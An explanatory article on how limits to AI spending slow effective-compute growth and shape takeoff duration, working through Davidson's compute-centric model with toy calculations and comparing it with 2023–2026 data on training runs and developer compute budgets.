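# How limits on AI spending slow the growth of effective compute, and what that means for takeoff speed

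## What do effective compute and takeoff speed mean?

Developers build modern AI systems by running very large calculations on specialised chips, and larger calculations have generally produced more capable systems. In the decade to 2023, the largest calculations grew about fourfold a year, mostly because developers spent more on them. Spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, so forecasters want to know how much AI progress will slow when spending growth does, and whether that will happen before or after AI can do all the intellectual work that people now do. Takeoff usually means the transition from AI that can do a modest share of that work to AI that can do all of it.

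### Counting compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. In a training run, a computer passes data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of FLOP it takes. By early 2023, developers had carried out a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Growth of 0.3 OOMs a year means doubling every year, and 0.5 OOMs a year means growing by a factor of about 3.2 every year.

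Training now has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining once took 90–99% of all training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The later stages now matter more, so a count of training compute that leaves them out can be misleading.

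Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Effective compute takes account of this saving: it is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to some base year. If the methods of 2025 needed only a tenth as many FLOP as those of 2020, each FLOP in 2025 would count as ten "2020 FLOP". Tom Davidson set out the resulting identity in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy:

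effective compute in the largest run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

When quantities multiply, their growth rates in OOMs add:

growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give growth rates for the decade before 2023: about 0.5 OOMs a year from spending, 0.1 from cheaper compute and 0.4 from algorithms. The table applies these rates for one year to a hypothetical run that costs $100 million. The starting price comes from the main text of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, where an Nvidia A100 chip rents for $1 an hour and performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which works out to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

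| Quantity | Growth in a year | At the start | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on the run | 0.5 OOMs (×3.2) | $100 million | $316 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.1 OOMs (×1.26) | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 0.6 OOMs (×4.0) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.4 OOMs (×2.5) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 1.0 OOM (×10) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |

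Spending accounts for half of the growth in effective compute, but that share depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress, the hardest input to measure. A 2024 estimate was that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares its results with that estimate and finds a fall of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023–2025. However, it tracks the cheapest model to reach a level of capability, often after a more expensive model has already reached it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the algorithmic gain at about sixfold a year, or roughly 0.8 OOMs. At that rate, spending would account for a little over a third of the growth instead of half, and an end to spending growth would slow progress less.

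The term "algorithmic" is also broad, since it covers better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

The terms of the identity are also not fully independent, because some methods only help in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate this. A company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the efficiency gain looks like a factor of about 3.3. But if the company tries the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale and finds that the 2025 methods would need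 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain is only a factor of 2.5. Part of the efficiency gain in the first calculation therefore depends on the extra compute.

### Takeoff duration

People have used "takeoff speed" to mean several things. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. The researcher Paul Christiano asked whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Davidson measures an earlier period. He defines takeoff duration as the number of years from when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them.

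In that definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely, so diagnosing a leak counts as part of a plumber's cognitive work but turning the wrench does not. The definition weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses "readily" to mean that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work so that AI could take over the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. An AI that could handle a firm's accounts only after the firm spent three years rebuilding its records would not meet the one-year condition.

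An AI can automate a task only if it can perform the task and there are enough running copies to replace everyone who does it. If an AI could write emails as well as any office worker, but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it could perform the task but not automate it.

Davidson acknowledges that the 20% starting point is arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because one or two isolated successes, such as driving, could account for it. He thought 50% was too high because AI might be transforming the economy by then. AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

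The definition concerns what AI *could* do, whether or not anyone uses it, so it measures the takeoff of capabilities. Economic impact can grow at a different speed. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the post that accompanied the report, Davidson expected about three years between the capability milestones. He thought going from actual use in 20% of tasks to actual use in more than 95% would take about ten years, even if the AI reliably did what people wanted. New technologies spread slowly, the workers and organisations that stand to lose will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. Physical work such as building a house also requires machines and materials, however capable the AI is. But if firms adopt more advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones, impact will catch up and may rise faster than capability did.

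Limits on spending first affect training, and through it, capability. But the pace of capability growth is connected to the pace of AI's economic impact, because money for the next training run comes partly from what AI earns or what investors expect it to earn.

### The compute requirement and the gap

In 2023, Davidson's median estimate was that training AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This means that experts in 2020 could have trained such a system with that much compute, after two to five years of experimenting at the new scale. The estimate is about 300 billion times the compute of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run, though better algorithms would provide part of the increase. Davidson called the estimate highly uncertain. It also assumes that current approaches would succeed with enough compute, which people who think a breakthrough is still needed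 would dispute.

The idea of a compute requirement came from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors because it estimated the requirement partly by comparison with brains and biological evolution. Cotra combined a wide range of possible requirements with forecasts of algorithmic progress and of the size of training runs to estimate when runs would become big enough. In that model, algorithms and hardware improved at steady rates, and spending on the largest run grew by only 3% a year once it reached about $200 billion. Davidson made two large changes: progress in algorithms and hardware depended on how much research went into them, with diminishing returns, and AI could take over part of that research, and of the wider economy, before it could do everything.

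For the latter change, Davidson needed points on the scale for both partial and full automation. The effective FLOP gap between them is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20% of them. His best guess was 4 orders of magnitude, with anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. In the central case, AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and can perform all of them at 10³⁶.

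The evidence for that guess is thin and conflicting. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which gives about 5 OOMs. Comparisons between human brains of different sizes suggest about 2, but they extrapolate far from a small correlation ("extrapolating heroically", in Davidson's words). They also rely on a single scale of intelligence, when AI may be much better suited to some jobs than to others. If it is, the gap could be wide, because AI could do the easiest 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. However, giving AI a fifth of someone's job is awkward. If that is hard to do without reorganizing the workplace, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may already be close to doing them all.

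Given a gap and a rate, the first estimate of takeoff duration is a division:

takeoff duration ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ average growth of effective compute

A gap of 4 OOMs takes four years to cross at the table's rate of 1 OOM a year, and eight years at 0.5 OOMs a year. Davidson calls this calculation a slight oversimplification, since automation also needs enough chips to run the finished AI. The average growth rate during the crossing depends on the compute requirement, because a low requirement would place the crossing in years when spending can still rise quickly.

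All of these guesses date from 2023, and Davidson has since changed his view. In response to new measurements by the AI evaluator METR, he wrote in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and improving faster. This judgement covers only one field, so it does not convert directly into a new figure for the whole economy, but it is a reason to treat 10³⁶ as an early guess and to take lower requirements seriously.

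### Three measures of compute

The identity above describes the largest training run, but in news reports "AI compute" often means the computing that one developer devotes to research or the total stock of AI chips in the world.

The compute used in a run, measured in FLOP, equals the number of chips times the useful speed of each, in FLOP per second, times the length of the run. The hypothetical $100 million run, spread over 100 days, would use about 42,000 A100s. The world's stock of chips is vastly larger. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, the successor to the A100.

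A developer's research compute lies between these. It includes the run that produces a finished model, as well as experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and models that are never released. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Serving customers takes additional chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025 for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and developers rent much of the compute they use from other companies.

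Growth in a developer's compute spending is weak evidence about the last term of the identity, because its budget can quadruple without its training runs doing the same. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Even at the old A100 rental price, such a run would cost under $280 million, or less than 3% of that quarter's spending. A few runs could still have been much larger.

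### Slower growth and falling levels

Computing capacity can also keep rising while its growth slows, although a slowdown is easy to mistake for a decline. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth has slowed a great deal, but the additions are still getting bigger, and each one increases the total stock.

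The same goes for spending on a training run. Saturation is the point after which that spending can grow only about as fast as revenue, the economy or the supply of chips. Suppose the run in the table reaches saturation after the first year, and its budget then grows with the world economy at 3% a year, or about 0.01 OOMs. If hardware prices and algorithms keep improving at their old pace, effective compute still grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year, which is slightly more than tripling. The run's physical compute would shrink only if its budget fell by more than about 20% a year, faster than compute gets cheaper.

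## Why would a lower compute requirement shorten the time to full automation?

The spending ramp is the period in which developers raise their spending on training much faster than the economy grows. The argument that a lower requirement shortens takeoff depends on how much of the crossing falls within the ramp. As premises and a conclusion, it is:

1. Full automation needs some number of OOMs more effective compute than automation of 20% of cognitive tasks.
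2. Effective compute grows faster during the ramp than after it.
3. The ramp must end, because a training run cannot use more than all of the world's chips and spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.
4. The ramp ends at about the same time whether full automation needs a little compute or a lot.
5. With a lower requirement, the crossing starts earlier, so more of it falls within the ramp.
6. Therefore, for a gap of a given size, a lower requirement means a shorter takeoff.

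Premise 3 is hard to deny. Premise 4 is much easier to dispute, because AI's own success may be what attracts the money.

Davidson's summary of the takeoff report, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, gives two reasons to expect a faster takeoff if AI is easier to develop. One is that a low compute requirement limits the size of the gap. If full automation needed 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the requirement would be only 5.5 OOMs above the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run of the time, and the gap would have to fit within those 5.5 OOMs. Davidson's best guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* is a gap of 2–3 OOMs at that requirement and 5–6 OOMs at 10³⁸ FLOP or more.

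A low requirement also leaves developers more room to speed up, because the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips when the crossing began. Developers could increase that share during the crossing. This is the only one of Davidson's reasons that depends on the ramp, and comparing crossings of equal size isolates its effect.

### A toy model without AI automation

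Davidson first estimates the speed of the crossing with a toy model that leaves out any help from AI. He compares it to a world where developers only demonstrate the new AIs and nobody puts them to work. The model splits spending on the largest training run into the world's total supply of chips and the share of those chips that the run uses. The supply can keep growing for a long time, but the share soon reaches a ceiling.

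| Component | Continuous growth rate | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| World supply of chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | about 23% at first | 0.10 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 31% | 0.13 |
| Share of chips in the largest run | 72%, until it reaches a ceiling | 0.31 |

These rates add up to about 0.64 OOMs a year while the share is rising and 0.33 afterwards. Davidson's rounded totals are slightly higher, about 0.7 and 0.4, perhaps because he expects hardware to improve faster as research budgets grow. He based the 22% on chipmakers' past revenue growth, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War. He calls the inputs "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

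The summary gives the growth of the share as "3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but these two figures do not agree. Davidson's rates are continuous, so a rate of 72% multiplies the share by e^0.72, or about 2, each year. Tripling requires a rate of about 110%. The mismatch probably comes from the *Takeoff speeds report*, where Davidson guesses in the detailed discussion that the share will grow by an OOM about every two years (110%), but uses 75% when he adds everything up. The toy model fits the lower rate, since the difference between 0.7 and 0.4 OOMs a year is 0.3, which is what a share that doubles every year would add. A share that tripled every year would bring the total to about 0.9.

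### How long the crossing takes

Let G be the effective FLOP gap and H the headroom when the crossing starts, both in OOMs. Headroom is how much the largest run can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Effective compute grows at a fast rate f while that share is rising and at a slow rate s once it stops.

The rising share contributes f − s OOMs a year, so the headroom lasts for H ÷ (f − s) years. If AI crosses the gap before then, the whole crossing happens at the fast rate and takes G ÷ f years. Otherwise, the share contributes H OOMs in total, and everything else contributes s OOMs a year for the whole crossing time T. Together they have to cover the gap, so sT + H = G, which gives T = (G − H) ÷ s. Both cases fit in one formula:

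T = the larger of G ÷ f and (G − H) ÷ s

The larger value is always the right one because the crossing must satisfy two limits: effective compute cannot grow faster than f, and the share cannot contribute more than H.

With f = 0.7, s = 0.4 and 1 OOM of headroom, the share rises for 3.3 years, during which effective compute grows by 2.3 OOMs. Crossing a gap of 2 OOMs therefore takes 2.9 years. Crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes 7.5 years: 3.3 for the first 2.3 OOMs and 4.2 for the other 1.7. Davidson's rounded answers are "2-3 years" and "~8 years". The table gives the crossing time in years for other amounts of headroom, including none.

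| Headroom at the start | 2-OOM gap | 4-OOM gap | 6-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 OOMs | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 OOMs | 3.8 | 8.8 | 13.8 |
| 1 OOM | 2.9 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

One OOM of headroom makes the crossing 1.75 times as fast for a 2-OOM gap, 1.33 times as fast for a 4-OOM gap and 1.2 times as fast for a 6-OOM gap. It saves 2.5 years for both of the wider gaps, because the share contributes one OOM that would otherwise take 2.5 years at the slow rate. The speedup is smaller for the 6-OOM gap because those 2.5 years are a smaller fraction of a longer crossing.

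The speed-up cannot exceed f ÷ s, which is 1.75 here, because even with unlimited headroom the crossing could go no faster than f from start to finish. For a 4-OOM gap, headroom beyond about 1.7 OOMs makes no difference.

Correcting the inconsistency would change little. If the share really tripled each year, the 4-OOM crossing would still take 7.5 years, because the headroom would run out sooner but contribute the same total. The 2-OOM crossing would fall from 2.9 years to 2.5, and the maximum speed-up would rise to about 2.2.

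The formula also allows a rough comparison between the effects of the ramp and the size of the gap. The crossing takes 3.75 years with a low requirement (a gap of 2.5 OOMs and 1 OOM of headroom) and 13.75 years with a high requirement (a gap of 5.5 OOMs and no headroom). The gaps are the midpoints of Davidson's guesses for 10³⁰ and 10³⁸ FLOP. Of the ten-year difference, 7.5 years come from the smaller gap and 2.5 from the ramp. Most of the link between easy AI and fast takeoff in this model therefore comes from the smaller gap rather than from limits on spending, and a simulation that lowers the requirement and the gap together will make the ramp look more important than it is.

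The ramp can make less difference if more growth continues without it. At the pre-2023 rates of 1 OOM a year before saturation and about 0.5 after it, the ramp could at most double the speed. With Ho and colleagues' higher estimate of algorithmic progress, the rates would be 1.4 and 0.9, and the maximum speedup would fall to about 1.6 times. These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when compute growth slows. If algorithmic progress slows too, the rate after saturation is lower and the ramp matters more.

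A much faster ramp would have a much larger effect. Davidson thought it conceivable that a determined effort could raise the share by 2 OOMs in a single year. For example, one company might buy most of a year's output from Nvidia or the chipmaker TSMC and use it for a run 100 times larger than any before. With a 2-OOM gap and 2 OOMs of headroom, the crossing would take ten months instead of five years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives such a rapid scale-up a central role in takeoffs of under a year. But he also thought it conceivable that one OOM would take four years, because developers would have to spread a single run efficiently over far more chips and factories might have to switch from other chips to AI chips.

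Even the ten-month crossing involves no sudden jump in what AI can do. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared Davidson's picture to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep.

### When the crossing falls outside the ramp

Premise 5 assumes that the ramp has already started when the crossing begins. In Davidson's model, spending takes off when governments, investors and large companies "wake up" to what advanced AI could be worth. He guesses this will happen when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, and considers it very likely to have happened by 20%. If they woke up late, a low requirement would shorten takeoff by less. A 2-OOM crossing that began a year before the ramp would take 3.3 years instead of 2.9, and one that began five years before it would end before the ramp could speed it up. A very low requirement could therefore give a slower takeoff than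 a moderate one. This concern is mostly hypothetical now, since spending on the largest runs had already been climbing for a decade by 2023.

Lowering the compute requirement shortens the crossing most when the crossing starts during the ramp and finishes after it. During the ramp, each OOM of growth in effective compute uses up about 0.43 OOMs of headroom (0.3 ÷ 0.7). If the requirement is 1 OOM lower, the crossing starts at 1 OOM less effective compute, with 0.43 OOMs more headroom, and takes about 1.1 years less. Once the whole crossing fits inside the ramp, lowering the requirement further doesn't shorten it. If the whole crossing happens after the ramp, a slightly lower requirement makes it start earlier but not go faster. For a 4-OOM gap, a change in the requirement can shorten the crossing by at most 4.3 years, from 10 years to 5.7.

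Those 10 years also assume that the world's supply of chips keeps growing at 22% a year. Spending on chips will eventually reach a limit of its own. If its growth then fell to 3% a year, matching the economy's, the slow rate would drop from 0.4 to about 0.32 OOMs a year, and a 4-OOM crossing would take between 12 and 13 years. Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast has a similar slowdown when spending reaches its limit. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates that effective compute in that forecast grows by 0.36 OOMs a year before the limit and 0.26 after it, so a 4-OOM gap takes 11 years at the first rate and 15 at the second. The slower crossing takes about 1.4 times as long, a little below the toy model's maximum ratio of 1.75.

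Premise 4 is less secure. If AI needs a great deal of compute and progress is disappointing for a decade, investors might hold back until AI can do a fifth of cognitive work and then invest heavily. The ramp in spending would then happen during the crossing to full automation, however late that came, and a high compute requirement would slow the crossing only a little.

Davidson's own model works partly this way. He expected the largest run to use a rising share of the world's chips until 2030. He assumed the share would then stay constant until the world woke up, which preserves the remaining headroom. If AI reached the 20% mark before 2030, which he thought would happen only if it needed less than about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, there would be 1–3 OOMs of headroom at the start of the crossing. If it got there later, there would be 1–2 OOMs. With the midpoints of those ranges, 2 and 1.5 OOMs, a 4-OOM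 crossing takes 5.7 years in the early case and 6.3 in the late one. The difference is about half a year, whereas it would be more than four years if a late crossing had no headroom.

So the strength of the argument depends on what drives spending. If spending follows what AI can already do, the headroom will still be there when the crossing starts, and the compute requirement hardly matters. If spending follows what investors hope AI will do, developers may use up the headroom before then. Spending in 2026, such as Anthropic's multibillion-dollar compute budget, fits the second case better, if AI is still short of the 20% mark.

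Davidson noted that this implies, strangely, that making training runs as large as possible before AI became very capable would leave no room for a sudden leap later. He did not recommend doing so, because a burst of early spending might also draw the world's attention to AI and bring advanced AI forward by many years, leaving less time to make it safe.

The ramp could also happen without training runs using a rising share of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that the computing power used for frontier training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, while the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold, so the share in use at any moment has barely changed. The total compute used in a training run has grown faster than the supply of chips mainly because runs last longer, and Epoch AI thinks runs of more than a year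 are unlikely under current conditions.

The world's computing power has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. His rates for chips and FLOP per dollar together imply growth of about 1.6-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI finds in quarterly additions since 2024. The argument still holds if the fast growth comes from chip production, since that must also slow eventually. But the end of the ramp would then depend on factories, electricity and total spending on chips, and less on how large a share one developer could buy.

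### Faster takeoff and earlier arrival

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the spending ramp to make a different argument, that AI able to do all cognitive work will probably arrive either this decade or much later. He argued that developers could go from training runs costing millions of dollars to computing clusters costing hundreds of billions, but that their spending could then grow only about as fast as the economy. He also expected some gains in hardware and algorithms to be temporary, such as those from switching to chips designed specifically for AI. Effective compute would therefore grow by more orders of magnitude in the 2020s than in several later decades combined, and if that growth was not enough to produce such AI, the wait would be long.

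Suppose the compute requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, there is a 7% chance each year of reaching the requirement. At 0.4 OOMs a year, the chance is 4%. AI is therefore most likely to arrive in the years when effective compute grows fastest, even if nobody has any idea how hard the problem is.

Aschenbrenner's argument about dates does not involve a gap between the compute needed for partial automation and for full automation. He could be right about the dates even if the two needed almost the same amount, in which case takeoff would be very short whenever it happened. The takeoff argument would apply even if everyone knew the exact compute requirement and the arrival date.

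At the toy model's rates, with a 2-OOM gap and 1 OOM of headroom today, full automation comes in 2.9 years if AI is at the 20% mark now. If the requirement is 3 OOMs higher, AI reaches the 20% mark in 5 years and full automation in 10. The higher requirement delays full automation by 7.1 years but lengthens takeoff by only 2.1, because the other 5 years pass before takeoff begins. A forecaster who confuses the two arguments could therefore greatly overestimate how much longer takeoff will be.

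### Could late arrival make takeoff faster?

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), raised the opposite possibility, that takeoff could be very fast if AI arrives late, because so much compute will have accumulated by then. The toy model cannot test this because it leaves out any work done by AIs. In reality, capable AIs could help design their successors, and more chips would allow more of these AIs to run.

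In one calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report*, a developer spends four months and 10³² effective FLOP training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks. It then uses a tenth of the same computing power to run copies of that AI as researchers. Each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, so the developer can run about 100 million of them. Davidson estimated that they could double the efficiency of AI algorithms in about a month if they did not have to wait for experiments. If training instead required 10³⁶ effective FLOP and each copy needed the same compute to run, there would be 10,000 times as many copies.

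By the same arithmetic, a low compute requirement makes a fast takeoff less likely. If training took only 10²⁸ FLOP, the developer could run about 10,000 copies of the AI. Davidson guessed that about 20,000 good human researchers were working on AI software, so 10,000 AIs would be useful but would not transform the field. There might also be too few chips to replace everyone whose job AI could do, so AI might quickly learn to do every task but take longer to automate them all.

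However, most of this effect would come near the end of the move from 20% to 100% automation, or after it, because the 100 million copies exist only once AI can do everything. If they then improved their own algorithms very quickly, superintelligence would soon follow, even though reaching full automation might have taken many years. Kokotajlo and Davidson also measure takeoff differently. The AI Futures Project measures it from when AI can do all of a developer's coding to superintelligence, so a late surge affects its forecasts much more.

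Spare compute could also help earlier, by letting weaker AIs think for longer. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected that if full automation had not arrived by about 2035, there would be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of the best available AIs. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best improved a model's performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought such methods could cut the training run needed for full automation by 1–3 OOMs. If they took 1 OOM off a 4-OOM gap, crossing it with no headroom would take 7.5 years instead of 10, the same saving as 1 OOM of headroom would give. But longer thinking would also help AI reach the 20% mark sooner. If it lowered both thresholds equally, the gap would not shrink and takeoff would only start earlier.

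Compute could also accumulate if training runs stopped growing while chip production continued. At Davidson's rates, five years of this would add about 1 OOM of headroom, which developers could then use in a late ramp. But someone would have to keep buying the chips. That might happen if existing AI products were profitable enough, though a loss of faith in AI that stopped training runs from growing would probably hurt chip sales too.

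A late crossing with no headroom would be as fast as an early one with 1 OOM of headroom if the extra compute raised its average speed by a third for a 4-OOM gap, or by three quarters for a 2-OOM gap. These increases are modest compared with the effect of AI help in Davidson's simulations, which makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast overall. A late crossing could therefore be as fast as an early one if it got noticeably more of that help.

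Whether a lower compute requirement would shorten the time to full automation depends on how far AI researchers can get without more chips. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AIs go from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months, mostly by getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments. In others, this progress stalls until more compute is available. Kokotajlo's suggestion is strongest in the first case, where the existing stock of chips is enough. In the second, the speed of takeoff depends on how quickly that stock is still growing, and a late takeoff would be slower. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates.

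## How fast have AI spending and training compute grown?

Davidson picked the growth rates in the toy model at the start of 2023. They can now be compared with nearly four years of data, but the figures called "AI spending" differ by a factor of about a thousand. The largest known training run cost roughly $1 billion, OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and worldwide AI investment that year comes to about $1 trillion.

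### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of the five largest language models at any given time has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This rate, equal to 0.7 OOMs a year or a doubling every five months, has made the largest training runs about 10,000 times larger. Growth was a little slower over a longer period and a wider range of models, at 4.1-fold a year since 2010 according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and 4.4-fold according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

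The last two years of the record are much less certain. In Epoch AI's database, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, followed five months later and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

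Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025. But developers also seem to have stopped making their training runs larger for a while. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models took less compute than Grok-3.

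Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests one reason is that companies were putting much of their compute into experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a company wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before paying for a long training run. Grok 4 also made larger models look like a poor investment, because xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

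Epoch AI expected training runs to return to their old trend, though perhaps not for long. In September 2025, its *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. To reach that in five years, compute would have to grow fourfold every year. Any delay raises the required rate, so after one year without growth, compute would have to grow 5.6-fold in each of the other four.

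### More dollars or cheaper compute

Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 49% a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), spending contributes 0.54 a year and cheaper compute 0.17, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. The split was similar before 2023, when Davidson's rates were 0.5 OOMs a year for spending and 0.1 for cheaper compute.

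Some of the extra spending went on longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Larger clusters of chips probably contributed the most.

The 49% figure has a fairly wide margin of error, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or 0.13 to 0.22 OOMs a year. Epoch AI calculated the figure by dividing the peak computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in practice, and how close they get depends on the software and on the network that connects them.

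OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, and rents do not always follow purchase prices. The hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. Developers renting at those prices got fewer FLOP per dollar, so they could increase their compute only by spending more.

### Budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reports that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew about fourfold a year and its electrical capacity about threefold. News reports put its cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals cover both research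 and serving customers.

Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, allow a rough separation of the cost of serving customers from the cost of research and development. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of this cost went to serving customers and most of it to research and development, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

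More than half of $8.945 billion is at least $4.5 billion, so Anthropic spent more on research compute in six months than in all of the previous year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and about $2.7 billion on running finished models, based on press reports of the company's projections. Anthropic's total bill rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, about $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third.

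According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The cost of a frontier training run was rising about as fast when runs were still getting bigger, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the pause in record-breaking runs. Both companies had the budget for larger runs and spent it on other things.

### Capital spending and its share of GDP

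News coverage focuses on the capital spending of the few very large technology companies that own much of this computing. Capital spending is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings and chips. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

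That quarter's spending was also 84% of their total for 2024, which implies that they spent about $250 billion that year. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Their forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion: $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Alphabet, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. In January, they had expected to spend about $640 billion in 2026.

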